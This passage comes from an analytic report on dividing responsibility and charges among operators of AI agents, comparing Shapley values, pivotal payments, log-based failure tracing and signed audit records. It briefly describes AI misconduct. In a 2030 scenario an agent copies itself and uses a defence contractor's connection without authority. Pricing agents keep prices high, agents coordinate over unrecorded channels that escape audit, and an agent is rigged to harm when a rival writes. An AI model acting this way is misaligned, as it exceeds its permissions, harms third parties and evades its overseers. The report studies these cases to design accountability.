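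The match between this judgment and the weighted formula is only limited evidence for the formula, because with two wrongdoers some pair of weights will fit any division of the second loss. Ferey and Dehez show that, for harms that build up in sequence, the weights can produce every division in which each group pays at least the harm it would have done alone and at most the harm it added to the total. The 25% figure came from the court's judgment about fault, and the formula only reproduces it.

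The two conditions also cannot both be met in some cases of overdetermination. If five agents act and any three of them would have been enough to cause the loss of 100, no single agent added to the loss. One condition then requires each agent to pay nothing, but the other requires the five together to pay 100.

### Groups that restrict what others can do

An agent can also do harm by leaving others with fewer options. George and colleagues simulated robots and pedestrians on a grid, where each could stay still or move up to four squares in one of four directions. They measured one agent's influence on another by how many collision-free moves the first took away from the second. If two pedestrians block the same path, removing either one frees no moves, so an individual measure gives both zero. George and colleagues solved this by removing whole groups and counting the moves that became available.

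This also shows how agents combine. Some restrict another agent by themselves, some do so only jointly, and some make a difference only once others have closed off part of the space. George and colleagues ranked agents in tiers by finding the smallest groups that restrict an agent, then looking for other agents that restrict it further. In a scene with a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of them by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure.

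In that scene, the tiers and Shapley values ranked the agents almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1. Tiers can take less computing because they do not always require evaluating every subset of agents. Because tiers give only an order, not the size of each agent's share, George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values afterwards to divide any penalties. Their simulated agents followed fixed rules and did not learn or react to each other, so language model agents competing for the same appointments or stock might be much harder to analyse.

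### Blame for failing to coordinate

Blame may depend less on what an agent did than on what its operator knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court could base the calculation on what a person should have known instead of what they believed.

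However, judging each agent by its own beliefs can excuse everyone. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 people fishing in a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each person correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and therefore overfishes too. An individual measure gives each of them almost no blame, because the fish would have died even if that person had held back.

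Friedenberg and Halpern instead calculate the group's blame first, then divide it among the members using the Shapley value. The group's blame is the amount by which it could have reduced the probability of the harm by coordinating, multiplied by (M − c)/M, where c is the extra cost of coordinating and M is a number that sets how much costs count. In the fishing example, the group's blame would be small if the people had no common language, because coordinating would have been very difficult, and large if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

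In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill, which fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that any number of members could have applied social pressure, each raising everyone's chance by 5 percentage points at a cost of 100. Changing their own vote would have cost this member 2,000. On these assumptions, the group's blame is 0.39 and the member's share is 0.073. If changing their vote would have cost only 500, the member's share rises to 0.12. A member with the original beliefs and costs who voted yes still gets 0.022 for not putting pressure on the others.

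By this standard, an AI operator whose own agents behaved well could share the blame for not trying to organise the rest. AI agents can exchange messages easily, which would make a failure to coordinate harder to excuse. But the calculation depends on beliefs and costs that logs don't record, and a small change in either can greatly change the result. It is therefore more useful for thinking about blame than for deciding how much each party should pay.

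Some philosophers doubt that group blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss David Cooper, who in 1968 compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a definite amount contributed by each. This is a good reason not to treat a Shapley value as a measurement of a share of blame that already existed. It is a weaker objection to using one to divide compensation, because somebody has to pay for the damage even if the blame has no natural division.

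### When the busiest agent gets the most blame

Dividing a harm by contribution can penalise whoever does most of the work. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) raise this objection in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, saying that such results may not fit people's intuitions about responsibility in a shared task.

Suppose that one AI agent processes 900 insurance claims and gets 1% of them wrong, while another processes 100 and gets 5% wrong. They make 9 and 5 errors. If every error costs the same, the Shapley value assigns almost two thirds of the total cost to the first agent's operator, even though that agent was much more careful.

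The problem comes from comparing each agent with no agent at all. If a competent agent would also have got 1% wrong, then compared with that agent, the first is responsible for no excess errors and the second for 4.

Qi and colleagues likewise propose judging each party by what it should have known. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. If the person would have avoided a mistake that the AI made, they hold the AI and the designer of the hand-over mechanism responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake, they hold the person responsible for cases the AI passed on, and the AI and the designer responsible for the rest. This method identifies the responsible parties but does not determine each one's share.

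A standard of reasonable conduct would also change the database bills. Suppose three operators each send 10 thousand requests an hour and the fourth sends 5 thousand, the amount that is best for the group. The damage is 153. If the calculation assumes that a missing operator would have sent nothing, the careful operator owes 22 and the others owe 44 each. If it assumes that a missing operator would have sent 5 thousand, the careful operator owes nothing and the others owe 34 each, and the owner and the other users bear the remaining 50. To set the standard at 5 thousand, the owner also has to know what requests are worth to the operators, which the meters do not record.

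## Do calculated shares give operators the right incentives?

Everyone can accept how much each operator pays for an incident, and the method that set those shares can still do little to prevent the next one, because deterrence depends on how much an operator would save by behaving better. When all four database operators send 10 thousand requests an hour, an equal split and the Shapley value both charge each of them 50. If one operator then cuts back slightly, the damage falls by 10 per thousand requests cut, but the operator saves only 2.5 per thousand under the equal split and 6.25 under the Shapley value.

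### Shapley charges cover only part of the marginal harm

An operator that sends x thousand requests out of a total of X thousand owes a Shapley share of xX/8. Sending another thousand raises its own share by (x + X)/8, but also raises everyone else's. With four equal operators, the sender bears five eighths of the harm it adds and the other three bear the rest. Each operator therefore stops when its gain from another thousand requests, 10 − x, equals the increase in its share, 5x/8, at x ≈ 6.15. The damage is 75.7, which the four payments of 18.9 cover. The net gain is 94.7 out of a possible 100, compared with 64 under an equal split.

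When damage rises faster than the load, a rule that collects only the total damage has to charge less than the marginal harm, because charging everyone the full marginal harm would bring in more than the damage. At the best load of 20 thousand requests, for example, a price of 5 per thousand would collect 100 for damage of 50. When the first few harmful acts do most of the damage and later ones add little, Shapley charges instead exceed the marginal harm and deter too much.

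Larger groups make the problem worse, because the fraction each operator bears of the harm it adds falls towards a half. Ten operators sharing the same database would send 4.2 each instead of the ideal 2.9, for a net gain of 111 out of a possible 143, which is still far better than the loss of 320 under an equal split. With a hundred operators, the net gain would be only 34 out of a possible 192. But if the owner enlarged the database in proportion to the number of operators, the net gain would never fall below 89% of the best possible.

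Shapley charges do have an advantage over the ambient taxes that pay subsidies. Because the budget balances, operators that cooperate are together charged for exactly the damage they cause, so their best joint plan is to send 5 each.

A regulator that requires shares to add up to the total harm may also have few alternatives to the Shapley value. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, studied games in which agents choose which resources to use and share the resulting costs or benefits. They proved that only the Shapley value and its weighted variants always divide the full cost or benefit and guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

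That guarantee does not carry over to every setting. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors, who each decide whether to take part. If the platform pays in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no stable outcome in which each contributor makes a definite choice, but there is always one if it pays according to leave-one-out contributions. In that case, if each contributor's costs are small compared with the budget, even the worst such outcome gives the platform about half the best possible value. These results concern rewards with diminishing returns, so they are only a warning about charges for harm.

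### Charging each operator for the difference it makes

A pivotal payment charges each operator its leave-one-out contribution, which for the database is X²/8 − (X − x)²/8. The operator cannot change the second term, which is the damage the others would have done without it. So another thousand requests cost the sender X/4, the full marginal harm, and each operator sends 5 thousand.

At that load each operator pays 21.9, and together they pay 87.5 for damage of 50. Each gains 37.5 from its requests and so keeps 15.6, which is exactly what its requests add to the total gain after subtracting the extra damage they cause. An operator whose requests do more good than harm therefore has no reason to leave, whereas it would have one under a full-damage charge without a refund. Its bill also depends less on what its rivals do. If one of them sends another thousand requests, the bill rises by about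 1.25, compared with 5 under the full-damage charge.

Economists know this payment from the Clarke mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 for making joint decisions. Each participant reports what every outcome is worth to it, and the organiser chooses the outcome with the highest total value. Each participant then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total value to everyone else, and it can never gain by misreporting. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) proposes such payments for AI agents that learn in a shared environment, so that each agent pays for "the exact social harm it causes other agents".

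Unlike a pivotal payment, a Clarke payment also counts what the other operators gave up. Without one of the four operators, the best plan for the other three would be to send 5.7 each. They give up some of those requests to make room for the fourth, which raises its charge from 21.9 to 23.2. A Clarke payment also requires the organiser to collect everyone's valuations before the agents act, which a platform could do more easily than an open website. A pivotal payment requires only meters and a way to calculate the damage.

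The owner can return some of the money. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) describes a family of schemes that combine the Clarke payment with a refund. Each participant's refund depends only on what the others report, so nobody can influence their own refund and the incentives stay the same.

The database owner could go further and refund the entire surplus. To calculate an operator's refund, it would multiply together the requests of each pair of the other three operators, add up the products and divide by eight. If everyone sends 5, each refund is 9.4 and each net payment is 12.5, so the four payments equal the damage, as they would at any other load. This does not contradict Holmström's theorem, which covers payments based only on the total. But the method depends on the simple formula for the damage, and even an operator that sends nothing receives a refund.

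Researchers who train teams of software agents use the same principle to set rewards. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the "wonderful life utility", which rewards an agent with the difference between the team's result and what it would have been if the agent had never existed. Later researchers call this a difference reward. A simpler reward is the whole team's result, given to every agent, which corresponds to the full-damage charge. Both rewards stop an agent from gaining at the team's expense, and *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) argues that such a system cannot have a tragedy of the commons. But an agent learns more slowly from a team reward, because everyone else's actions obscure the effect of its own. AI agents that learn from their operators' bills would probably also respond better to pivotal payments than to the full-damage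 charge.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain that the best outcome for the group is always an equilibrium under leave-one-out payments. But other equilibria may exist, and some of them are bad.

### When nobody makes a difference

Pivotal payments fail when harm is overdetermined. When all four operators send 10 and crash the database, every leave-one-out contribution is zero, so no operator pays for the loss of 100 or gains by cutting back.

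The same rule gives operators a strong reason not to overload a database that is still working. Suppose each operator sends 6.25, which puts the load exactly at the limit of 25. An operator that increased its load to 10 would gain about 7 but owe the whole 100, rather than the quarter it would owe under an equal split.

Shapley charges do slightly better once everyone is overloading the database. Each operator then owes 25. If one of them cut its requests to 5, it could no longer push any group of the others past the limit, so it would owe nothing and its net gain would rise from 25 to 37.5. But the other three would then have no reason to cut theirs, and the database would still crash at a load of 35.

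Other comparisons of worst cases also favour the Shapley value. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) ranks cost-sharing rules by the worst equilibrium each one allows. In one of its examples, the best possible rule did 1.17 times better than the Shapley value and 1.45 times better than leave-one-out payments. A regulator that chooses leave-one-out payments because they support the best outcome therefore also needs a way to steer operators towards that outcome.

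### When better behaviour increases the blame

An ideal rule would never charge an agent more for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this performance monotonicity. They studied teams of agents that pursue a common goal through a series of decisions, and defined the harm to be divided as the gap between the team's results and the best it could have achieved. They considered the familiar properties of the Shapley value, namely budget balance, symmetry, the null-agent rule and Young's condition, along with these:

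- **Validity.** The total blame never exceeds the gap.
- **Rationality.** No group receives more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- **Blackstone consistency.** An agent never receives extra blame because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

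It has been proved that no method can combine budget balance, symmetry, the null-agent rule and performance monotonicity. The Shapley value has the first three, so it cannot have the fourth.

The proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0, 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 in every other case. If both choose 0, the team earns 2 less than it could have. Either agent could have closed that gap alone by choosing 2, so each receives a blame of 1.

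Now suppose that the first agent chooses 1 instead. The team then earns 0.9 whatever the second agent does, so the gap shrinks to 1.1 and the first agent receives all the blame. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though its choice made the team earn more. An operator that had to pay for its agent's blame would therefore prefer the agent to do nothing.

This problem differs from the one in the database case, where cutting requests always lowers an operator's Shapley charge, but not by enough. It arises when one agent's improvement takes away another agent's chance to help.

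Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every possible group, the investigator calculates how much the group could have improved the results and divides that amount equally among the members who could have made a difference to at least one group. The investigator then averages these shares over all the groups. In the two-agent example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when that agent improves. The method guarantees such a fall only when the same agents could have made a difference before and after the change.

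The price is that much of the harm goes unassigned. In one simulation, four agents moved through a network and earned a reward at each step if enough of them chose the right action. At first they all chose the wrong one. The researchers varied how many agents had to change before the team succeeded. The design of the simulation implies these totals, as a percentage of the gap:

| Agents that must change | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
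|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

Banzhaf blame exceeds the gap in the second row, and leave-one-out blame is either four times too high or zero. Average participation never assigns too much blame, but it assigns almost none when success requires everyone. Many joint harms are of that kind, so average participation would be a weak basis for fines.

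Another simulation tested performance monotonicity directly. One agent steered across a grid with hazards, and a second could override it for a small penalty. The second agent planned its interventions using a prediction of the first one's behaviour, and the researchers varied the accuracy of that prediction. The second agent performed best when the prediction was correct. Its blame was also lowest then under the leave-one-out measure and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

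The researchers then hid part of the agents' behaviour from the calculation. A simple estimate of the missing information usually gave some agents too much blame. A cautious version, which gave each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, avoided this but assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour, and conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Their simulations had at most four agents and did not test whether blame changed the agents' behaviour.

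### Registering under more or fewer names

All these rules assume that each name belongs to a different operator. Creating another account for an AI agent may cost almost nothing, and how the extra account changes the operator's bill depends on the rule.

An operator can easily exploit an ambient tax that pays subsidies by registering more than once. At a rate of 5 and a target of 20, an operator registered twice saves 10 for every thousand requests it cuts, which is at least as much as any of its requests are worth, so it sends none. The load falls to 15, each of its two names receives 25, and it collects 50 instead of earning 37.5 from the database. A third name would bring in another 25. Extra names are useless if the owner charges for load above 20 but pays nothing for load below it.

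The full-damage charge with a refund of 37.5 is harder to exploit, because the charge on each name normally exceeds the refund. But if one operator stops sending requests, the other three settle at a load of 17.1 and the damage falls to 36.7. Each idle name then yields a profit of about 0.8, so an operator with 33 names would do better by collecting refunds than by using the database. An agent could handle the paperwork for that many names much more easily than a person could.

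The balanced version of the pivotal payment is weaker still. If an operator adds one idle name and changes nothing else, its net bill falls from 12.5 to 3.1, and the other three operators each pay 15.6.

An operator cannot lower its Shapley charge for ordinary database damage by registering as several operators, because each share is proportional to the requests sent. But doing so can lower its charge for a crash. If operators sending 20, 10, 5 and 5 cause a crash that costs 100, the largest owes 58. If it registers as two operators that send 10 each, its combined charge falls to 47, while the charge for each of the two smallest operators rises from 8 to 15.

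Splitting can also raise a Shapley share. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, studied payments to companies that supply training data. If companies A and B are both necessary, each receives half the reward. If A divides its data between two names and all three pieces are necessary, each name receives a third, so A collects two thirds. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can both pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and be false-name-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by using several names.

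The incentive reverses for charges, and operators gain by merging. If four operators are all necessary for a loss of 100, each pays 25, but two that register as one pay about 33 between them instead of 50. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) studies networks where players share the value of the flow they carry, and gives one example in which a player gains by splitting and another in which two players gain by merging. A regulator using the Shapley value therefore needs to know how the harm arises to predict whether operators will try to split or merge.

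Pivotal payments reward operators for merging when marginal harm rises with the number of requests. Two operators that each send 5 requests pay a combined 43.75 if they stay separate but 37.5 if they merge. If all four merge, they pay exactly the damage of 50. Merging is fairly harmless because the merged operator still faces the full marginal harm and sends the same number of requests. It is worse if the operators keep separate names and secretly coordinate, because they would then cut back to 3.6 requests each to lower their bills.

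Splitting is a much more serious weakness when the harm has a threshold. The operator that sends 20 thousand of the 40 thousand requests owes a pivotal payment of 100 for the crash, because the database would not have crashed without those requests. If the operator divides them between two names, removing either name alone would not have prevented the crash, so it owes nothing.

Copying has a similar effect. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) assumed diminishing returns and analysed how a player's reward changes when it submits the same resource under a second name and the copy adds nothing new. In one of their examples, the player's total Shapley value rises from 2 to 2.33, its Banzhaf value stays at 2, and its leave-one-out contribution falls from 1 to 0 because the copy can replace the original. Under the leave-one-out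 rule, a data supplier who is paid for its contribution would avoid copying, but an operator who is charged for its contribution would benefit from it. If the operator's agents published the same false report from two accounts, neither account would owe a pivotal payment.

Under the Banzhaf index, splitting a name leaves an operator's total charge unchanged only when one name becomes two. When A and B are both necessary for a loss of 100, each owes 50. If A instead uses ten names, all of them necessary along with B, its combined bill falls to about 1 and B's falls to 0.1, so together they pay only about 1% of the loss. Scaling the charges up to equal the damage would recover the money, but Burnat and Davidson warn that scaling can also change whether splitting is profitable.

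They suggest two defences. One is a fee for each name, which limits splitting under the Shapley value because each additional name brings in less than the one before. The other is to group names that appear to belong together before calculating the shares. They tested this on simulated data suppliers. Splitting into three names raised a supplier's Shapley payment by 60%, and adding copies raised it by 74%. When near-identical data was grouped, a supplier that added copies received 4% less than it would have by being honest.

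Grouping by similarity did not help when a supplier divided its data without any overlap. A looser test of similarity also grouped unrelated suppliers, which raised the gain from splitting to 84%. Database requests from one operator's agents are also likely to have little overlap, since the agents have little reason to ask for the same record twice. The database owner would therefore need evidence of who controls each account.

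The table compares the main rules for the four operators, assuming that each acts separately under one name. The best load is 5 per operator, which causes damage of 50.

| Rule | What the owner must know | Requests each | Collected | Damage | Main opening for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Total damage, list of operators | 8 | 128 | 128 | Merging names |
| 5 per thousand of total load above 20, with a subsidy below | Total load, best load, list of operators | 5 | 0 | 50 | Extra names, collusion |
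| 5 per thousand of total load above 20, no subsidy | Total load, best load, list of operators | 5 | 0 | 50 | Little, if the load does not vary at random |
| Full damage, refund of 37.5 | Total damage, value of requests, list of operators | 5 | 50 | 50 | Many idle names, collusion |
| 5 per thousand of own requests | Each operator's requests, marginal harm at the best load | 5 | 100 | 50 | Hiding requests |
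| Shapley value | Each operator's requests, damage from every group | 6.15 | 75.7 | 75.7 | Splitting or merging, depending on the harm |
| Banzhaf index | Each operator's requests, damage from every group | 6.15 | 75.7 | 75.7 | Many names, when every part is necessary |
| Pivotal payment | Each operator's requests, damage without each one | 5 | 87.5 | 50 | Merging if marginal harm rises, splitting if the harm has a threshold |

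## Can the actions of AI agents be traced well enough to assign shares?

A database owner needs only a meter to charge operators for their own requests. Many other harms are harder to reconstruct. When a false price passes from one company's agent to another's, someone has to work out from the agents' messages which actions contributed to the loss before any formula can divide it. Researchers have automated part of this work, but mostly for teams of agents that have one owner and a complete log.

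### Finding the mistake in a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer a question, often by searching the web. A language model reads the log of each failure and names the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

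Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the correct answers, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which one was to blame.

Judges that read the whole log at once were best at naming the right agent, with an average of 53.5% of failures. The best average for finding the decisive step was 14.2%, from judges that read the log one step at a time, and guessing at random would have found about 12%. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the judges found almost none of the decisive steps.

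Scores have since risen a lot. On the same 184 failures, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. It first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how an error spread. In one failure, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, another agent overlooked a film in it, and the final answer was wrong. DeFA attributed the failure to the oversight, as the experts had.

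The highest scores come from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that found the faulty step in 91% of the benchmark's text failures. On two collections of naturally occurring failures, the same method found it in only 27% and 37% of cases.

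Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason for the gap. Inserting an error into a run can leave clues that are unrelated to how the error caused the failure. In one group of runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how well tracing would work after a real incident.

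Imperfect tracing can still deter harm, but innocent operators will sometimes be billed. Suppose a platform with four operators bills whichever one a tracing program identifies. The program is right 72% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. An operator that causes a loss of 100 expects to pay 72 for it, and about 9 for each such loss caused by another operator. Raising all bills by 39% would restore the full incentive, but each innocent operator would then expect to pay 13 per loss. This works only if the program's errors are random. An operator that learned which wording the program associates with mistakes could train its agents to avoid it.

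Tracing may be more reliable over many incidents than for any single one. In one hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall, though they were often wrong about individual failures.

The agents in these benchmarks belonged to one team, shared a goal and left a single log, so the scores don't show that anyone could trace a harm among agents run by different operators. Such agents may have conflicting goals, and each operator may hold only part of the record. The harm may also arise without any agent making a mistake. The pricing agents that kept prices high did what their operators had asked, and each database operator's agents may have retrieved exactly the data that operator wanted.

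### Signed records and missing commands

A log is weak evidence against one party if another party could have edited it. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) designed an auditing system for groups of agents and robots whose makers, operators and insurers might blame one another after an accident.

In Audita, every agent signs each message with a cryptographic key, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The system regularly seals these messages into a record that nobody can alter without the others noticing. An auditor can then check who wrote each message, in what order, and whether any are missing.

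After an incident, Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then calculates a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for each party. If either of two commands alone would have caused the accident, each sender's degree of responsibility is 1/2, even though neither command was a but-for cause.

Audita can also hold a party responsible for failing to act, because each agent's duties are recorded in advance. If a safety checker should have ordered a halt and did not, Audita treats the missing order as an event and works out what would have happened if the checker had sent it. To confirm each suspected cause, it replays the incident with that cause changed. Its final report distinguishes breaking a duty from causing the harm, since a party can do either without the other.

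Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language model agents solving school mathematics problems. Of 145 failures, 138 involved both an agent that worked on the problem and the agent that combined the answers, so blaming one agent would have missed part of the cause. The average error in the assigned degrees of responsibility was 0.59 for a language model judge, 0.22 for Shapley values and 0.16 for the version of Audita that was not given the correct answers.

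This comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined the true degrees much as Audita calculates them. Shapley values perform a different task, dividing a total, but they were still more accurate than Audita when the agents ran on the smallest model.

A second set of tests used simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita exactly recovered the responsibility built into the simulations. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while language model judges assigned blame every time, even when the instructions allowed them to answer "none". A platform that used such a judge to decide whom to bill would charge someone even for accidents that were nobody's fault.

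Signatures protected innocent parties from forged messages, but not from an operator that misbehaves under its own name. Such an operator can program its agent to do harm only when a rival's message arrives, which makes the message a genuine cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, the targeted rival always became a full cause. Audita never found the rival at fault, because the rival had kept to its duties. Shapley charges and pivotal payments have no such protection, so they would charge the rival for harm that the operator had arranged.

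Audita has several limitations that matter for joint harms:

- It can replay an incident exactly only if the agents run on fixed models in a controlled setting. With models hosted by other companies, it can only estimate how likely the outcome was to change.
- It sees only recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, about 16% of the responsibility became invisible. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination between agents among the risks of multi-agent systems.
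- The time it needs doubles with each additional possible cause, and it can handle about eight in one second. At that rate, twenty would take over an hour and thirty about seven weeks.
- It covers events that happen at a definite moment, such as a crash, but not harms that build up gradually, such as slow database answers or months of high prices.

The verdict also depends on which duties are on record. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, 69.8% of the findings of fault changed. Unrelated companies would first have to adopt the same recording system and agree on what each agent owes the others. Even then, Audita's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, and Du and Chen intend them as evidence for a court or insurer, not as shares of the damages.

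### A claimed limit on dividing responsibility

Better records may not be enough if nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do together. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no method can fairly divide all the responsibility among individuals. They require a method to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** Only those who affected the outcome can be responsible for it.
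- **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one party must have more than a negligible share.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the smallest such loop, and n the number of people and agents in that loop. The proof then has four steps:

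1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can be responsible.
2. Each member must predict the actions of at least one autonomous agent, which is supposed to limit its foresight of the outcome to 1 − A.
3. By the foreseeability bound, each share is then at most 1 − A, and all the shares together are at most n × (1 − A).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if n × (1 − A) is less than 1, or in other words if A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

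Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold 1 − 1/n the Accountability Horizon. For one person and two AI agents, it is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody. The threshold rises to 0.9 for a loop of ten parties because more parties can share the responsibility. If people review what the agents produce but the agents never react to them, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

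The second step is doubtful. A person may be unable to predict any agent's next action and still be almost certain of the outcome. Someone watching thousands of agents use a small database can expect it to crash without knowing which request will crash it. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit of 1 − A leaves it out. The argument is therefore more convincing for rare surprises than for predictable harms such as overload. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but as they say, this only checks that the model is internally consistent.

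Even if the theorem holds, a scheme for charging operators can work without completeness, that is, without the charges adding up to exactly the damage. Pivotal payments and ambient taxes can both lead operators to send the database the ideal number of requests, and neither has to meet this condition. When only the total load is known, Holmström's theorem implies that requiring charges to equal the damage hinders deterrence.

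Compensation is different because a victim needs the whole loss repaired, but this doesn't require determining each individual's share. An insurer or a common fund could pay, or a court could apply joint and several liability. Strict liability also need not stay within the foreseeability bound. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if the group, rather than each of its members, needs to have caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. The theorem is best read as a warning against claiming that some individual is to blame for every part of a loss.

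### Counting agents that copy themselves

Every method of tracing assumes that somebody can tell one agent from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this can be with a story set in 2030. An AI agent offers to speed up a homeowner's internet connection, and the homeowner accepts. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the route.

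Arbel and colleagues distinguish the problems of "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can reward or punish the units themselves.

Thin identity is usually enough to divide responsibility for a harm between operators. If all eighteen copies work for the same operator, their actions can all be counted towards that operator's share, without deciding whether the copies are one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues consider thick identity necessary because people will not always be able to control their agents, and when they can't, holding them liable may not change the agents' behaviour.

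One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would count in law only if they carried the company's digital certificate, which the managing agent could use itself or lend, with limited permissions, to other agents. Every certified action would then be traceable to the owners.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from competition for resources. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so those managing an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. An A-corp that lent its certificate carelessly would lose its assets and eventually fail. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and they would avoid causing harm because paying damages would use up their resources.

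The certificate would work best where an agent needs legal backing, such as to sign a contract or borrow money. But an agent can overload a database or copy a false report without a certificate, so websites and platforms would have to refuse agents that could not show one. A-corps might also make identity splitting easier if one owner could set up many of them, each with few assets, and was not liable for their debts. A registry that listed owners would let a regulator add up the actions of all the companies with the same owner, but the regulator would also need the power to make the owner pay.

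### What the records would reveal

An agent identifier shows whose agent made a request, while shared logs show what each agent did and which messages it was responding to. A website operator can require visiting agents to provide identifiers, but an investigator needs the logs of every company involved to reconstruct a chain of events across them.

Standards for both are at an early stage. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to record events. Du and Chen argue that such records also need to be signed, linked and sealed if they are to settle disputes. They list several efforts that might help:

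- a 2026 draft for an "agent audit trail" at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet
- common conventions from the OpenTelemetry project for recording what AI systems do
- ERC-8004, a proposal for public registries of agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain

A shared format would make it easier to combine logs from different companies, but would not prove that the logs were accurate. An internet draft is also just a proposal, so companies are free to ignore it. Reid and colleagues still count standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

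Even when detailed logs are cheap to store, they can expose customers' personal information, an operator's instructions to its agents, and its plans for trading or pricing. Letting rivals read each other's logs might even cause harm. Some of the pricing agents kept prices high when they could see the full history of their rival's prices, which a shared log would provide.

An operator can keep its log private by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. After an incident, the operator would show the log itself to a court or an independent auditor. The fingerprint proves only that the log has not changed since the operator made the fingerprint, not that the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

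How much an operator has to reveal also depends on the charge. The database owner needs only the number of requests from each operator, not what the agents were looking for. Dividing the loss from a copied price error would require the messages themselves. Where a count is enough to set the charge, collecting full logs would reduce privacy with very little benefit.

### When operators would choose to keep logs

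A regulator can let operators choose whether to keep records. *Regulating Pollution with Endogenous Monitoring* (Millock, Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) proposes a similar choice for polluters. Those that install monitoring equipment pay for their own emissions, and the rest face a less favourable rule, so polluters that can monitor themselves cheaply have a reason to do so.

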